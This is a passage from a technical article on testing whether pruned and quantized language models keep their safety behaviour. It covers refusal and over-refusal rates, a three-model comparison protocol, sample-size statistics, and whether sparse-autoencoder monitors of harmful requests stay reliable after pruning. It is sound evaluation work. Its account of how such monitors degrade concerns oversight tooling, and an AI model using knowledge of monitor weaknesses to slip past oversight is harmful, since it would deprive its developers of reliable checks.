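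NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) describes a model pruned from the 9-billion-weight Nemotron Nano 2. NVIDIA distilled it on 213 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it in two stages, with a small second stage to reinforce safety. Three stages of reinforcement learning followed, aimed at instruction following and tool use. Adding safety training after pruning is better than relying on the parent's alignment training, but only a test after the last stage can show whether its effects lasted.

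### What developers publish

Public safety results for pruned models are scarce. NVIDIA's card for the 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B gives scores for instruction following, video games, hallucination and long inputs, but none for refusing harmful requests or for over-refusal. NVIDIA may have tested these internally, but a user can't tell from the card how the pruned model compares with its parent on either.

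On its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page, Meta claims that the quantized versions of the small Llama 3.2 models have the same levels of trust and safety as the rest of the Llama collection because it trained and evaluated them with its own data and frameworks. That is a reason to expect good behaviour, but it does not replace measuring their refusal rate.

Developers should publish results for the exact file that people download, because compression after pruning can change the model's behaviour again. NVIDIA reports that storing Nemotron 3 Nano 4B in 8 bits preserved 100% of its accuracy, measured by the median across benchmarks, but individual scores in its model card changed considerably. With reasoning on, the score on a test of airline customer service fell from 33.3 to 25.3, while one instruction-following score rose from 50.1 to 56.5. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but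 the median would not show them either way.

### Comparing three models on the same prompts

All these remedies target refusals, which developers already know to be at risk. To find changes that nobody predicted, a developer can give the dense, pruned and retrained models the same prompts and look for differences:

1. Collect a broad set of prompts: harmful requests of many kinds, harmless requests that resemble them, ordinary questions, several languages, long conversations and tasks with tools.
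2. Keep these prompts out of calibration, retraining and the choice between recipes. Where possible, take them from different collections too.
3. Run all three models with the same settings, and run the dense model more than once to see how much its answers vary on their own.
4. Label each response as a refusal, an answer or incoherent text, and report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.
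5. Count the flips in each direction.
6. Read a random sample of the changed answers, including those to ordinary questions.

Step 2 matters most for methods like SparseGPT, whose results in Xu and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the calibration text. If test prompts leak into the calibration set, they could make such a method's results look better than they should.

Including the pruned model before retraining shows where each change came from. For a harmful request, the informative patterns are:

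| Dense | Pruned | Retrained | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Retraining repaired damage from pruning |
| Refuses | Answers | Answers | Pruning lost the refusal, and retraining didn't restore it |
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Retraining lost the refusal |
| Answers | Answers | Refuses | Retraining added a refusal |

A single prompt can follow any of these patterns by chance, so the counts matter more than individual cases. If the developer doesn't plan to retrain, comparing the first two models is enough.

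The developer should also save every response, because automatic labels can be wrong. Dhoka and colleagues had to re-score their safety results after fixing their refusal classifier. The fixed version still missed 12% of the refusals in their hand-labelled sample, and 6% of the responses it counted as refusals weren't refusals. If a model correctly refused 300 harmful requests, a similar classifier would report about 36 failures. Someone has to read the apparent failures before counting them, and also read a sample of the apparent refusals.

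Step 6 makes the test useful for finding unexpected changes. If one kind of problem makes up 5% of the changed answers, reading 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To help find possible problems, the developer can also feed the dense model's answers to the other two models and read the prompts on which their next-token predictions differ most.

The test still can't detect behaviour that none of the prompts elicits, but it doesn't require the developer to decide in advance what each prompt should reveal.

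### How many prompts are enough?

Small tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on a share $p$ of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Prompts with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
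|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model with a perfect score on 300 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would give about 10,000 harmful answers to a million such requests.

The bound assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. Suppose a developer tests 30 harmful tasks with ten jailbreaks each, for 300 prompts in total. If the model tends to treat all versions of a task alike, the 300 prompts give little more information than 30 would, and the failure rate could be almost 10% even if the test finds no failures. Adding tasks is usually more useful than adding versions of the same task.

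When comparing two models, only the flips (prompts that one model refuses and the other doesn't) provide evidence of a one-sided change. If pruning had no overall effect on refusals, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that six flips would all go the same way, such as six lost refusals and no new ones, would then be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. For five flips, it would be about 6%, which does not meet the usual 5% standard.

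If pruning makes a share $a$ of refusals disappear and adds a share $b$ of new ones, both as shares of all prompts, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{a+b} + 0.84\sqrt{a+b-(a-b)^2}\,\big)^2}{(a-b)^2}$$

| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | about 290 |
| 3% | 1% | about 780 |
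| 2% | 1% | about 2,350 |

Three hundred prompts are enough to detect a fairly large loss of refusals, but detecting a one-point change takes thousands. The same calculation applies to over-refusal, which must be measured on a separate set of harmless prompts.

A developer who tests many behaviours will also see some false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if nothing has changed. The sensible response to a surprising result is to test again with new prompts of the same kind.

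### Do interpretability tools still work?

Some developers also inspect a model's internal activations, for example to detect harmful requests. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature might correspond to a topic, a grammatical pattern or a request for something dangerous. Developers train these dictionaries on the dense model, so pruning could make them inaccurate.

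Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested existing dictionaries on two pruned Gemma models. On the dense Gemma 3 1B, the dictionary left 1.1% of the variation in the activations unexplained. At 50% sparsity, this share rose to 2.4% with Wanda and 7.7% with magnitude pruning. On Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained share rose from 26.7% to 37.3% with Wanda. Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers can keep using existing dictionaries on models pruned with Wanda, at least up to moderate sparsity.

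That conclusion seems too strong. The same pruning raised Gemma 3's perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so the dictionary was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that no longer worked. Accurate reconstruction isn't evidence that the model still works, or that its features still do what they did before.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and found that rarely active features were more likely to have a close match than common ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. If safety features are rare, this may mean that they tend to survive pruning, but the matches may also depend on the dictionaries' starting values. Dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting values shared less than 4% of their features. If the dense and pruned dictionaries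 started from the same values, rare features may match partly because training hardly changed them.

The matched features were also no more important to the model's predictions than the others. When the researchers switched off individual features, the effect differed by at most 1.2% between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, also tested whether changing features still has the intended effect. In one test, they switched off features to remove a false association, such as one between gender and profession. In another, they checked whether switching off a concept's features affected that concept and no others. The table shows averages across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, where higher is better. The reconstruction score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the dictionary's output replaces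 the real activations.

| Version at 50% sparsity | Reconstruction | Removing a false association | Changing only one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, for comparison | 0.987 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Wanda | 0.987 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.986 | 0.230 | 0.033 |
| Magnitude | 0.968 | 0.182 | 0.013 |

With Wanda, reconstruction was unchanged, but the two kinds of intervention became 12% and 27% less effective. A developer who checked only reconstruction would have missed this loss. The results differed on Mistral-7B, where one intervention score rose slightly after Wanda pruning and the other fell by 8%. In Gemma-2-2B, the middle layers were the most sensitive overall, so tools that read those layers need the most careful checking.

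Neither study tested models retrained after pruning, and retraining could rearrange features further. Before relying on an old monitor, a developer should run it on labelled harmful and harmless prompts in all three models and compare its missed detections and false alarms. If the monitor has become unreliable, they can train a new dictionary on the pruned model or a joint dictionary on the dense and pruned models. A joint dictionary can show what changed between the two models, but each new pair needs its own training run.
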